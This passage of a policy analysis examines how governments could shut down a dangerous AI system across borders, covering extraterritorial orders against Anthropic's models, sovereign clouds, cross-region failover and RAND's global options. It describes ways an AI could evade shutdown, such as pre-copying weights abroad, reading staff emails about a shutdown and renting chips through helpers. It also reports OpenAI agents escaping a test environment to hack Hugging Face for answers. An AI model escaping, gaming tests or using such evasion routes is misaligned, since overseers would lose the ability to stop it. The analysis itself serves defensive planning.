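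Redirecting traffic would work against some AI systems but not others. Suppose a program on a hijacked laptop sends each question to a model in a data center and acts on the answers. Like one of McColo's bots, the laptop would get no instructions once the data center was cut off. But if the laptop has its own copy of the weights, it can keep working without a connection to the data center. That would be harder to stop than Sality, whose bots had to contact one another to get new orders.

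### How an AI system would differ from a botnet

Advanced AI needs much scarcer hardware than criminal servers do. A botnet controller can run on a cheap ordinary server, and MaxiDed's customers could choose among hundreds of suppliers. A server with eight leading AI chips costs several hundred thousand dollars, so MaxiDed's revenue over seven years would have bought about ten of them. A large population of AI copies would therefore find it much harder than a gang to replace a seized site, though a small number of copies could still rent enough machines.

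A hyperscale company that owns the hardware is also more likely to help than CyberBunker's managers, who were hiding from the police. It is a lawful business with a lot to lose from defying a court, and it knows who pays for each machine, whereas German prosecutors could not identify most of CyberBunker's customers. McColo's upstream providers were lawful companies too, and they acted within days of seeing Krebs's evidence. But Spamhaus had already complained about McColo for several years, so a lawful company may do little until someone with influence presents a convincing case. Criminals also used MaxiDed to rent machines from lawful companies that may not have known how the machines would be used, and an AI system or its human helpers could try the same.

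An AI system could recover from a takedown faster than criminal groups have. Srizbi's operators needed two weeks to get new control servers working, and LockBit needed five days. Much of that time went to human work, such as finding a new host, registering addresses and restoring backups. An AI system that had already opened accounts and copied its weights elsewhere might switch over in minutes. Police would then have to take down every known site at nearly the same moment, as Endgame's members do, and would not get a second chance five months later.

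Surprise would also be harder to achieve. The CyberBunker raid worked partly because the managers were in a restaurant when it began, and Emotet's operators did not know police were inside their systems. An AI system running inside a cloud company might be able to read staff emails about shutting it down. Officials could avoid email by meeting the company's managers in person, but every extra country and company involved would add people who might mention the operation online.

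Action against a dangerous AI system would also have to meet a higher standard. Cutting spam in half for several months clearly benefited everyone with an email account, but destroying half the copies of the AI system might achieve very little if the rest could make new ones. The partial success of past police takedowns is therefore less encouraging than it seems.

AI can also help investigators. Shadowserver notes that Microsoft used it to expand its part of the June 2026 operation, and Schurter (2026), in *Wie Ermittler mithilfe von KI 200 Server von Cyberkriminellen lahmlegen konnten*, credits it with helping to disable more than 200 servers. Investigators could use AI to find the machines running an AI system and draft requests to their hosts much faster, but judges and hosting companies in each country would still have to act on those requests.

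## Can a government reach data centers abroad through company headquarters?

A government can reach data centers abroad through a company's headquarters if the company obeys and can control the machines remotely. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent a letter to Anthropic, and about four hours later Amazon announced that, at Anthropic's request, it was withdrawing two of Anthropic's models from its cloud worldwide. One of them had been available from data centers in Sweden. A host state can make this harder by forbidding the company to comply or by requiring local staff to run the machines.

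### How an order travels

An extraterritorial order is a legal order by one state that affects people, data or equipment in another. Since a state cannot send its own agents abroad, its court or ministry gives the order to a company the state can punish at home. The company's engineers carry it out through the control plane, the software a cloud company uses to start, stop and configure machines. An engineer in Seattle uses much the same commands to stop a server in Stockholm as to stop one in Virginia.

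The government can often act through either the AI developer, which can withdraw its model, or the cloud company, which can suspend the developer's account or stop the servers. Richardson and colleagues found that American companies operate 48 percent of foreign data center projects by value. They call such operators "jurisdictional hooks", meaning that the operators give a government a legal claim over machines it could not otherwise regulate.

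Engineers at headquarters need a working network connection to shut down servers abroad, and they cannot lock a circuit breaker there or check in person that the racks are off. A colocation company may have no access to its customers' servers, so its headquarters would have to call local technicians, who are subject to the host country's laws.

A home state can order a company to hand over data or to cut off service. Handing over data means copying files while the machines keep running, and the host government may never hear about it. Users notice a cutoff within minutes, so the host has a chance to object. American law on handing over data is fairly clear, but much of the law on cutoffs is untested.

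### Handing over data

The main dispute over data began in December 2013, when a judge in New York approved a warrant for the emails of a suspected drug trafficker. Microsoft handed over the account information it kept in the United States but refused to produce the emails, which were in a data center in Dublin. It argued that an American warrant had no force in Ireland. The US government answered that Microsoft's staff could use a computer in the United States to retrieve the emails, so nobody would have to search in Dublin.

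A trial court agreed with the government, but an appeals court ruled for Microsoft in 2016 because Congress had not said that the relevant 1986 law applied abroad. The Supreme Court heard the case in February 2018. Congress passed the CLOUD Act in March, the government obtained a new warrant under it, and the Supreme Court dismissed the case as moot.

The CLOUD Act requires communications and cloud companies under American jurisdiction to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they store it. The government still needs a warrant or another suitable order. A company has 14 days to object under the act, and must reasonably believe two things:

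1. The customer is not an American citizen or permanent resident and does not live in the United States.
2. Handing over the data would create a material risk of breaking the law of a "qualifying" foreign government.

A foreign government qualifies only if it has a data-sharing agreement with the United States and gives companies a similar right to object. Britain and Australia were the first to reach such agreements. Even then, the judge may cancel or change the order only after finding that the conflict is real and that the interests of justice favor doing so. If the conflict is with the law of a country that doesn't qualify, the company has to rely on older case law, under which judges weigh the interests of both countries. The judge can still order the company to break the foreign law.

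In June 2025, a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, to guarantee under oath that Microsoft would never give American authorities French citizens' data without France's agreement. Carniaux said he could not guarantee it, but that such a transfer had never happened. He also said that Microsoft would contest requests it considered unfounded. Even if the data was stored in France, American authorities could still order an American parent company to produce it.

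After an AI emergency, investigators could use a CLOUD Act order to get a customer's records from servers abroad. The order would not stop the AI system, because the Act deals with disclosure and gives nobody the power to switch off a machine.

### Two disputed cutoffs in 2025

In February 2025, President Trump sanctioned Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, over the court's investigations of Israel. The sanctions made it illegal for American companies to provide services to Khan without permission. The Associated Press reported in May that Microsoft had canceled Khan's email account and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider.

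The dispute is over who disconnected Khan's account, not over the sanctions or whether he lost it. Microsoft said that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process and had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. That could be true whether Microsoft cut off one official or the court removed the account itself to protect everyone else's service. Public reports do not settle which happened. Either way, American sanctions ended one person's use of an American service in the Netherlands, without any public order to a data center.

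The other case involved Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft. Nayara has about 8 percent of India's refining capacity. The European Union sanctioned it on July 18, 2025, and four days later its employees lost access to Microsoft email and other services. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored service by July 30.

Nayara and Microsoft agreed that the services had stopped but disagreed about whether Microsoft had to stop them. Nayara argued that neither American nor Indian law required it. European sanctions bind companies incorporated in the EU and business done there, and Microsoft has large European subsidiaries, but it did little to explain its legal reasoning publicly. So the pressure came from the EU, a third jurisdiction where Microsoft does a lot of business, rather than from the customer's government or Microsoft's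 home state. Nayara could also challenge the cutoff in India's courts, and it had its email back in about a week.

Both cases concerned office software. The first known use of a headquarters order to withdraw an advanced AI model came a year later.

### The order against Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026. It has the same underlying capabilities as Claude Mythos 5, which the company offered only to selected users, but more safeguards against misuse. According to press reports summarized in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then raised concerns about Fable with senior officials. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and one of its cloud providers.

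The administration and Anthropic described the problem differently. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, as saying that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could help make a cyber weapon work. Sacks said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic called the method narrow and said that, in the demonstration it reviewed, the model had found a few minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find.

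Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter on June 12. It required a license before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could access either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Because the company could not reliably tell which users were foreign, it cut off access for everyone.

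Anthropic had 90 minutes to withdraw its newest model, according to a source familiar with the company cited in IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*. In a notice timed at 9:26 p.m., four hours and five minutes after the letter arrived, Amazon told customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions" (preserved in Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia*, 2026). The notice does not show when the last request stopped, or whether Anthropic had cut off its direct customers sooner.

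At launch, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offered Fable from northern Virginia and Stockholm (AWS, 2026). So the order went from Washington to Anthropic, then to Amazon, and took effect in Sweden that night without any Swedish official having to act. Other models on the same service, including Anthropic's Opus 4.8, kept working, whereas cutting power to the Stockholm data center would have stopped all the models running there.

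### Was access to a model an export?

The government used an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it now needs a license for something. Such a letter takes effect without public notice, a hearing or a judge's approval. The Commerce Department had often used these letters to stop shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world.

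According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited two provisions. The first is a regulation on users who work for military intelligence in certain countries, such as Russia and China. That is an odd basis for banning a Swedish hospital or a Canadian employee, and the letter did not name any military intelligence use. The second is a part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

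The harder legal question is what Anthropic would have been exporting. Rozenshtein considers three possibilities:

| Possible export | Does export law cover it? | Whom would a control affect? |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Most clearly, since they are the technology itself | Foreign staff who can reach the weights, but not ordinary users |
| Particular answers, such as help with a cyberattack | Arguably, if they contain controlled technical information | Foreign users who ask for such help |
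| Any use of the running model | Doubtful, since the rules have not traditionally covered foreign use of online software | All foreign users |

The order covered all three. Under the export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country, but only if the technology is "released." The Harvard Law Review essay doubts that a chatbot's answer is a release, because the user never sees the weights or source code. The government could reply that users can copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. But the rules already exempt a program's machine-readable code in a similar situation, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

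The government would have a stronger argument about copies of the weights in foreign data centers. If Amazon ran Fable on servers in Stockholm, it presumably had the weights there, and sending weights to Sweden looks much more like an ordinary export than answering a question from Sweden does. An export license requirement is a better tool for keeping a model out of a foreign data center than for controlling who uses a model running in an American one. It is less clear that the requirement could force a company to delete a copy already abroad.

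In January 2026, the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, but it had not become law when the letter arrived. On June 23, a company sued the government, arguing among other things that Fable's answers were protected "informational materials". When the models returned a week later, no court had ruled that the order was lawful. The AI Kill Switch Act, proposed in July, would give officials more direct power over the developer.

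Anthropic obeyed an order it disagreed with. It could have sued before complying, but it would have risked prosecution in the meantime. Its large government contracts and planned stock market listing also gave it reasons to avoid a long fight. A weak legal basis may therefore be enough to get a quick shutdown from a company like this, but it also leaves few protections against misuse. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

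### Nineteen days without the models

Al Carns, a British member of Parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable (Nolan, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, 2026). The loss also weakened allied countries' cyber capabilities (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. The immediate damage was limited because other models were still available and few organizations could have come to depend on Fable, which was only days old.

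The government lifted the controls in stages. On June 26, it let Anthropic provide Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It removed the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. Foreign users therefore waited longer than some American ones, although the original shutdown had affected everyone. A Japanese engineer's test, Classmethod's *利用再開された「Claude Fable 5」をAmazon Bedrockで検証してみた* (2026), found Fable active again in five Amazon regions, including Ireland and Tokyo, but Stockholm was no longer listed. Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the reported bypass method more than 99 percent of the time.

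Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on procedures for these and future models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to restore the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

The order also affected companies that had not received one. On June 26, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request. It got approval for a broad launch in July. An executive order signed on June 2 had called for a voluntary framework for companies to show the government their most advanced models before release, and had explicitly stated that it did not require licensing. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues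 that no single step created a licensing system, but that the export controls made it risky for a company to refuse a "voluntary" request.

Adam Conner, who wrote that article for the liberal think tank, followed it in October with *The Many Open Questions* on the legal website Lawfare. Conner (2026) pointed out that the administration had still not published its framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters a great deal to host states, because if officials in Sweden or Malaysia cannot examine a model before it arrives, they may have to rely on Washington to tell them that it is dangerous.

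The order was a good test of how quickly a home state can withdraw a commercial product worldwide, but a much weaker test of whether it can stop an AI system that is out of control. Fable was not resisting, Anthropic knew where it was running, and every customer reached it through accounts that Anthropic or its partners could close. The letter did not require Anthropic to destroy the weights, and the company's American employees could still have used the models internally. An order to headquarters would also do little about copies outside the company's control. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) notes that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. They also lose control if somebody steals the weights.

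### When the host forbids compliance

Blocking laws forbid companies to obey certain foreign orders, and many of them deal with data. France has restricted the transfer of commercial and technical information for foreign legal proceedings since 1968, and China forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or police without approval. Neither rule would necessarily stop an American company from turning off a server, because that does not transfer any data.

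The EU's Blocking Statute of 1996 forbids European companies, including the European subsidiaries of American ones, to comply with listed American sanctions, mainly against Cuba and Iran. In 2018, Telekom Deutschland ended its phone and internet contracts with the German branch of Bank Melli, an Iranian bank under American sanctions. The bank sued, and in 2021 the EU's highest court held that the ban on compliance could apply even if no American official had given the company a direct order, and that a German court could cancel the termination. But the German court also had to consider whether keeping the contracts would cause disproportionate losses to Telekom Deutschland, whose parent group made about half its revenue in the United States.

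The statute would not apply to an order like the one against Anthropic unless the EU added the relevant American rules to its list. Even then, an American judge can consider a foreign ban but does not have to accept it as an excuse for disobeying the order. If a company could lose its American business by refusing, a modest European fine is unlikely to stop it from complying.

Local employees give the host more leverage, because its police can arrest them. In September 2021, Apple and Google removed an opposition voting app from their Russian app stores after officials threatened to prosecute their staff there. A host could use similar threats to keep a data center running. But this only works if the shutdown needs local staff, so it would not stop an engineer in another country from closing an account remotely.

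Sovereign clouds try to solve that problem by changing who can control the machines. The term covers several quite different arrangements.

| Arrangement | Example | What headquarters can do |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloud region | Amazon in Stockholm | Stop accounts and servers remotely |
| Separate cloud owned by the foreign parent | AWS European Sovereign Cloud in Germany | Give orders to its own subsidiary, whose local staff run the cloud |
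| Local company using foreign software | Bleu in France, owned by Orange and Capgemini, using Microsoft's software | Withhold updates and support |
| Equipment with no outside connection | Google's "air-gapped" cloud | Withhold updates and support; it has no remote access |

Amazon opened its European Sovereign Cloud in January 2026 and designed it to keep running if it loses its connection to the rest of the company. That protects against a sudden remote cutoff, but Amazon still owns the service, so an American court could order Amazon to give instructions to the service's German managers. Those managers would then have to choose between their employer and German law. Microsoft has promised to go to court if any government orders it to suspend cloud services in Europe, but this is weaker than promising to refuse, since Microsoft might lose.

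Bleu's arrangement gives the United States less immediate power, because a French company employs the people with administrator access. But the cloud still depends on Microsoft. If Microsoft stopped supplying it, the software would become more vulnerable each month without security updates, and new AI models might never arrive.

The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would use public purchasing to encourage these arrangements. The European Commission published it on June 3, 2026, nine days before the letter to Anthropic. Huynh sees the proposal as protecting the most sensitive work from the CLOUD Act and from a Chinese law that requires companies to assist state intelligence work, including abroad. For less sensitive work, a foreign provider would mainly have to keep data in Europe, which would do little to prevent a remote cutoff.

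The strong European standard would cover only about 10 percent of cloud contracts, according to Nolan, and the other 90 percent would stay open to all suppliers. The Commission also wants to triple the EU's data center capacity within five to seven years. If American companies run much of the new capacity, European police could reach more AI hardware, but the US government could still order many of the operators to stop using it.

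A sovereign cloud also creates a safety risk. If a dangerous model were running in Bleu's data centers, neither Microsoft nor the American government could stop it remotely, and the model's developer might not be able to either. The French authorities would have to act through Bleu or go to the data center. A government that removes foreign actors' ability to shut down a model should therefore make sure it can do so itself.

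### When two governments help or hinder each other

A data center with a foreign operator can be easier to stop than a domestic one, because both the host government and the operator's home government can act on it. For example, if each government independently had a 70 percent chance of acting in time, and either could stop the system alone, the chance that at least one would act would be 91 percent. If both had to act, the chance would be 49 percent.

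In practice, the US and Malaysian governments would not decide independently. Both would probably see much of the same evidence, and the same company would be telling both that everything was under control. Each might also wait for the other to act. Malaysian officials could reasonably assume that the US government understood an American model better, while American officials might see a data center near Kuala Lumpur as Malaysia's responsibility.

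Each government can also supply what the other lacks. The home state can order the operator's engineers to help the host find the right machines, and the host's police can confirm to the home state that those machines are still off.

Even two governments that agree can interfere with each other. If the host cuts the fiber lines first, it locks out the engineers at headquarters. If headquarters closes the developer's account first, it may delete records that the host's investigators wanted. When the company still controls its software, its engineers should stop the model before the host disconnects the site, but when the system may have taken over that software, the host should cut the outside connections first. Officials could agree on the order of these steps in advance for much less than the cost of a sovereign cloud.

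The host government and the company's home government are most likely to block each other when one wants the system to keep running and the other wants it stopped. A host that depends on a model for its hospitals or army may see an American shutdown order as an attack, forbid local staff to carry it out, and move the site to a disconnected network. The United States could still withhold chips and updates, but that might take months to have an effect. If the host wants to stop the system and the home government objects, the host has the advantage because it can cut the site's power, and engineers abroad cannot restart the servers without it.

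Using headquarters orders for political disputes makes that kind of conflict more likely. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Nolan that unilateral control might increase American leverage in the short term but encourage allies to depend less on American AI. After the Khan and Anthropic cases, a European government that received an urgent American warning might first ask whether the danger was real or whether Washington wanted something else. An order to headquarters can take effect in every region where a company operates on the same evening, which no host government's order can do. The United States will lose some of that power if its allies move their most important AI work to companies it cannot command.

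## Can an AI system keep running in another country after one host acts?

An AI system can usually keep running abroad after one host government acts, if someone has its weights and enough chips in another country. Cloud companies design their services to survive the loss of a site, and they run leading AI models the same way. The United States is the main exception, because it has so much of the world's AI compute that other countries could not replace that capacity for years.

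### Regions and failover

When equipment or a whole site in a cloud region fails, software can automatically move the work elsewhere. Engineers call this failover, and it is routine within a region. Mike Chapple, an IT professor at the University of Notre Dame, told Fortune that other data centers in the same availability zone can take over from a lost one, usually without anyone noticing.

Moving between regions takes more effort. w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* reports that after the drone strikes on Amazon's data centers in March 2026, the company urged customers to carry out their disaster recovery plans and restore their data from backups in other regions.

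A model is easier to move than a customer's database because many regions can hold identical copies of the weights, and each request contains most of what the model needs to answer it. AWS's *Global cross-Region inference* describes a service that can send a request to supported commercial regions worldwide. For customers in Zurich, AWS chooses the region based on current capacity and performance. It charges about 10 percent less for one Claude model if the customer accepts worldwide routing.

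Five days before the first drone strike, Amazon began offering Claude to customers in the UAE and Bahrain through this worldwide routing, as announced in AWS's *Introducing Amazon Bedrock global cross-Region inference for Anthropic's Claude models* (2026). Chips on another continent could have answered a request from Dubai. A country's hospitals and banks may therefore depend on a model that runs entirely abroad, on chips that their government cannot switch off.

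The largest developers also use more than one cloud company. Anthropic sells Claude directly and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) notes that Claude and ChatGPT already run in multiple data centers.

If police cut the power to a building without warning, automatic routing software may treat this as an ordinary failure and send the work abroad within seconds. If the cloud company is cooperating, officials should have it block the model from moving to other regions before police cut the power. Better still, the company could withdraw the model everywhere, as Amazon did with Fable in June. Failover across borders is therefore most dangerous when the companies refuse to help, have lost control of their software, or are under orders from another government to keep the model running.

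### An example with four countries

Suppose a developer has enough chips to run 100,000 copies of a model at once: 60,000 in the United States, 20,000 in Sweden, 15,000 in Japan and 5,000 in Malaysia. On a normal day its users need 80,000 copies. The table assumes that failover works perfectly and that the developer cannot rent more chips.

| Who shuts down its sites | Copies that can still run | Share of normal demand met |
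|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | 95,000 | 100% |
| Japan | 85,000 | 100% |
| Sweden | 80,000 | 100% |
| Malaysia, Japan and Sweden | 60,000 | 75% |
| United States | 40,000 | 50% |

If any one of the three smaller hosts shut down every chip on its territory, the model would still do the same total amount of work, because the developer keeps spare capacity for busy days and equipment failures. This supports the British government's argument that a country with little compute achieves little by acting alone.

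But the smaller hosts would matter a great deal after an American shutdown, because all 40,000 remaining copies would be in Sweden, Japan or Malaysia, where the United States could not send police.

How much a partial shutdown helps depends on the kind of harm. If the copies are sending millions of fraudulent messages, halving their number might roughly halve the damage. If they are trying to break into one power company, 40,000 copies may be as dangerous as 80,000.

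### Copying a model and running it

Sending a model abroad takes much less time than building a data center to run it. If the weights take up 2 terabytes, a connection of 10 gigabits a second can transfer them in about 27 minutes, and large data centers have faster connections. The weights would also fit on a pocket-sized drive.

Running the model requires chips that can hold its weights in fast memory. Leading chips hold 180 gigabytes each, so 2 terabytes of weights would take 12 of them, and the computation itself would need more memory. The smallest practical setup would therefore be two servers with eight chips each. Many companies rent that much hardware.

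A large population of copies needs much more hardware. At the earlier rough figure of 15 copies per eight-chip server, replacing the 60,000 American copies in the example would take 4,000 servers, with 32,000 chips in total. The servers would draw about 39 megawatts, more than most traditional data centers.

Chips in other countries have owners, and customers are probably already paying to use them, so an AI system that took over thousands of servers would displace customers who would complain. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the research organization RAND, Vermeer (2025) suggests that a rogue AI might have to search for computing power on scattered devices and overcome their defenses to get it.

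A paying customer with a plausible business could rent chips more easily. The owner of the chips would know who was paying but might not know which model was running. After one country shut down a dangerous system, other host governments could ask their cloud companies to report sudden large rentals and check who was behind them.

### China's ban on cryptocurrency mining

The closest thing to an experiment on this question is China's 2021 ban on cryptocurrency mining, which drove a large computing industry out of its main host country. Bitcoin miners run machines that make enormous numbers of guesses at a mathematical puzzle, and those who solve it earn new bitcoins. The effect of the ban is unusually easy to measure because anyone can estimate the world's total mining power from how quickly miners solve the puzzles.

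China's share of the world's Bitcoin mining was about three-quarters in September 2019, but it had fallen well below that by the time China banned mining. *Geographic shift*, a University of Cambridge analysis (Rauchs, 2021), found that global mining power dropped 38 percent in June 2021. That was roughly China's share just before the crackdown, which suggests that most Chinese miners stopped at about the same time. The mining that operators reported in China fell to zero.

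The rest of the world made up for the loss in about six months. Mining power reached its low on June 27, at 57 exahashes (57 billion billion guesses) a second, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). By December 21 it was back to 194, close to the level before the ban, and in February 2022 it reached a record 248. The low was 70 percent below the December figure, compared with a 38 percent fall for June, but it reflects only the worst day, and daily estimates are noisy.

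Much of the new capacity was in the United States, whose share rose from 16.8 percent at the end of April to 35.4 percent at the end of August. Kazakhstan's share rose from 8.2 to 18.1 percent and Russia's from 6.8 to 11 percent. These shares rose partly because China's disappeared, which would have raised every other country's share even without new capacity. But American mining power itself also rose, from 26 exahashes a second in June to 43 in August and 71 the following January.

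Not all of those machines had come from China. Manufacturers were still selling new ones, and Bitcoin automatically makes its puzzles easier when mining power falls, so miners elsewhere earned more and had a reason to expand. The six months are therefore a better measure of how long the industry took to replace its lost capacity than of how fast Chinese owners moved their equipment.

Kazakhstan's mining power peaked in October 2021, then fell 9 percent by January as miners faced power cuts and a week-long internet shutdown. The government raised taxes on mining and began acting against unregistered miners. A country that accepts computing expelled by another host may later reject it too.

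### The miners who stayed

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance thinks many Chinese miners probably stayed in China and kept working, disguising their location until they felt safer. Reported mining in China was zero in July and August 2021, then jumped to 30 exahashes a second in September, 22 percent of the world total. The Centre doubts that anyone could have built so much hidden capacity in a month.

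The center's data come from mining pools, groups of miners who share their earnings, and are based on where the miners' internet connections appear to be. This method placed several percent of the world's mining in Germany and Ireland, although the researchers knew of no significant mining in either country. The Chinese figures are therefore good evidence that covert mining existed, but they don't reliably show exactly how much there was.

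More than four years after the ban, China again had a 14 percent share of bitcoin mining, according to Reuters' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban*, which also gives an estimate of 15 to 20 percent. Mining was still officially illegal, but Xinjiang had cheap electricity that it could not send elsewhere, and some local governments had built more data centers than they could fill. Canaan, a maker of mining machines, got 2.8 percent of its revenue from China in 2022 and 30.3 percent in 2024. China's government has very broad powers over electricity and networks, but it was unable or unwilling to keep a profitable kind of computing out of its territory.

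AI hardware would be harder to move or hide than mining machines. One person can carry a typical mining machine, which works independently, needs very little internet capacity and can run in a shed if the power is cheap. A rack of leading AI chips weighs more than a ton and needs liquid cooling, and large AI jobs need fast connections between thousands of chips. Export controls also limit who can buy replacements. If a major host permanently closed its AI data centers, the rest of the world would probably need much longer than six months to replace them.

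Cryptocurrency miners had to plug in machines somewhere else before they could earn anything, but an AI developer with spare chips abroad could run its software there and resume work in less than an hour. Small AI operations could also stay hidden, much as small mines did.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities when the models got out of their test environment and into servers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to the test. The research institute METR found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

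Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and stopped it on its own servers. It announced this on July 16 in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and said it had reported the attack to law enforcement, but it did not yet know whose models were responsible. Five days later, OpenAI said the models were its own, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

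OpenAI (2026) said its security team had also discovered unusual activity, but acknowledged that Hugging Face had stopped the attack on its servers before the two teams made contact. About a week passed before OpenAI noticed, according to a Reuters report cited in *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days* (Moon, 2026). The company later deactivated the research model involved. Axios reports that OpenAI now says its improved monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

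None of these accounts mentions a government cutting power, entering a data center or seizing a server. Officials responded afterward with legal demands and the proposed AI Kill Switch Act. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August and that other state attorneys general asked it to preserve documents.

The companies' July statements do not mention any model copying its own weights. The agents seem to have reached other companies' servers over the internet while the models kept running on machines that OpenAI controlled. If so, shutting down those machines would have stopped all 700 agents, wherever their targets were.

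A government would first have needed to know which machines to shut down. Hugging Face described the attack in detail on July 16 but could not name the developer, so it could not have told police which company to call or which country the chips were in. Participants in a RAND exercise had a similar difficulty when they played senior American security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that finding out who was behind the attack emerged as a key need for shaping other countries' response.

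### When a system has spread beyond data centers

Barnett and colleagues, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think shutting down an AI system is fairly simple only while it is confined to data centers. If it has spread to other computers, they think shutdown would be much harder and are not sure it is possible. Their ideas for further research include shutting down parts of the electrical grid, disabling electronics over a wide area with electromagnetic weapons, and using cyber weapons that reach very large numbers of computers.

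This distinction doesn't cover a system that runs in data centers in several countries. Shutting down such a system is more a diplomatic problem than a technical one, because each site would be as easy to switch off as any other, but several governments would have to quickly agree to do it.

An AI system that spread to personal computers would also lose much of its ability. An ordinary computer cannot hold a 2-terabyte model in fast memory, and dividing the model among many homes would make it very slow, because home internet connections are far slower than the links inside a data center. The system would probably have to use a smaller, weaker model. But small models keep improving, so this limit will protect people less each year.

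Barnett and colleagues also suggest ways to keep a system from spreading. Cloud companies, online financial services and freelance job sites could check more carefully who their customers are, which would make it harder for an AI system to rent servers or hire people. Governments could concentrate AI chips in a small number of registered data centers and inspect them regularly.

The researchers say inspections face no technical obstacles, concentrating the chips would take significant work, and monitoring personal computers is far from ready. These grades are preliminary, and all three researchers strongly favor a halt. Still, it is hard to dispute their warning that AI hardware will become more difficult to track the longer governments wait, because companies install more of it every month.

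### RAND's three global options

Vermeer examined what the United States could do alone, at short notice, against an AI system that had spread around the world and threatened the survival of the government or of humanity. The paper covers three measures with global reach. It leaves out local ones such as cutting power to data centers, which Vermeer expects to be important in a wider strategy.

The most destructive option is to set off nuclear weapons in space. Each explosion would create an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can induce damaging voltages in electronics on the ground. At full strength, the pulse could put 500 volts across an antenna one centimeter long. But many data centers are windowless buildings with metal siding, and such a building would weaken the pulse about tenfold.

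Covering the contiguous United States with a strong electromagnetic pulse would take 50 to 100 nuclear explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Other nuclear powers could easily mistake the explosions for an attack on them. The pulses might also destroy the electricity and communications people would need to fight the AI system, and leave copies of it in shielded buildings unharmed.

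A second option is to shut down the internet. The United States could try to make the largest network companies stop directing traffic, or disable the central servers of the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the directory's 12 main operators are American, so disabling it might be easier. However, other computers keep copies of the directory, so most lookups would keep working for about a day, and an AI system might not need the names.

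Governments could also disconnect the internet physically, but it has more than 1,000 exchange points where networks meet, and more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and important groups of cables might disrupt most traffic. Vermeer thinks it is impossible to disconnect the internet completely on any useful timescale.

Even a successful internet shutdown would leave every existing copy running. It would prevent copies from coordinating or spreading, but governments would then have to find and remove them without the internet. A system inside a large data center would still have thousands of chips and the building's own network.

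The third option is to use other AI programs against the rogue system. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", which would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power the system needed, and "hunter/killer" AI, which would find and delete it. The defenders could run their programs on whole data centers, while the rogue system would have only the computing power it could take over. That advantage would disappear if the rogue system already controlled some data centers. Both ideas are speculative, and a hunter/killer AI powerful enough to win might itself be hard to control.

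Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, although the AI programs seem somewhat more promising. Vermeer suggests that if officials know which sites to target, cutting the power to a group of data centers or a region would probably be better than using an electromagnetic pulse. Countries that had planned together could take such local measures at the same time. In the four-country example, they would have to act almost simultaneously, because the weights could be sent to a fifth country within 27 minutes.

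## Who else loses service when shared cloud infrastructure is shut down?

Thousands of businesses, hospitals and public agencies could lose service if a government shut down an ordinary cloud data center to stop one AI system. Some would be in other countries, and some would not know they depended on the building. Shutting down a campus built for a single AI developer would affect far fewer. Officials can limit the damage by targeting the shutdown more precisely, but that takes more information and more help from the companies involved than cutting the power does.

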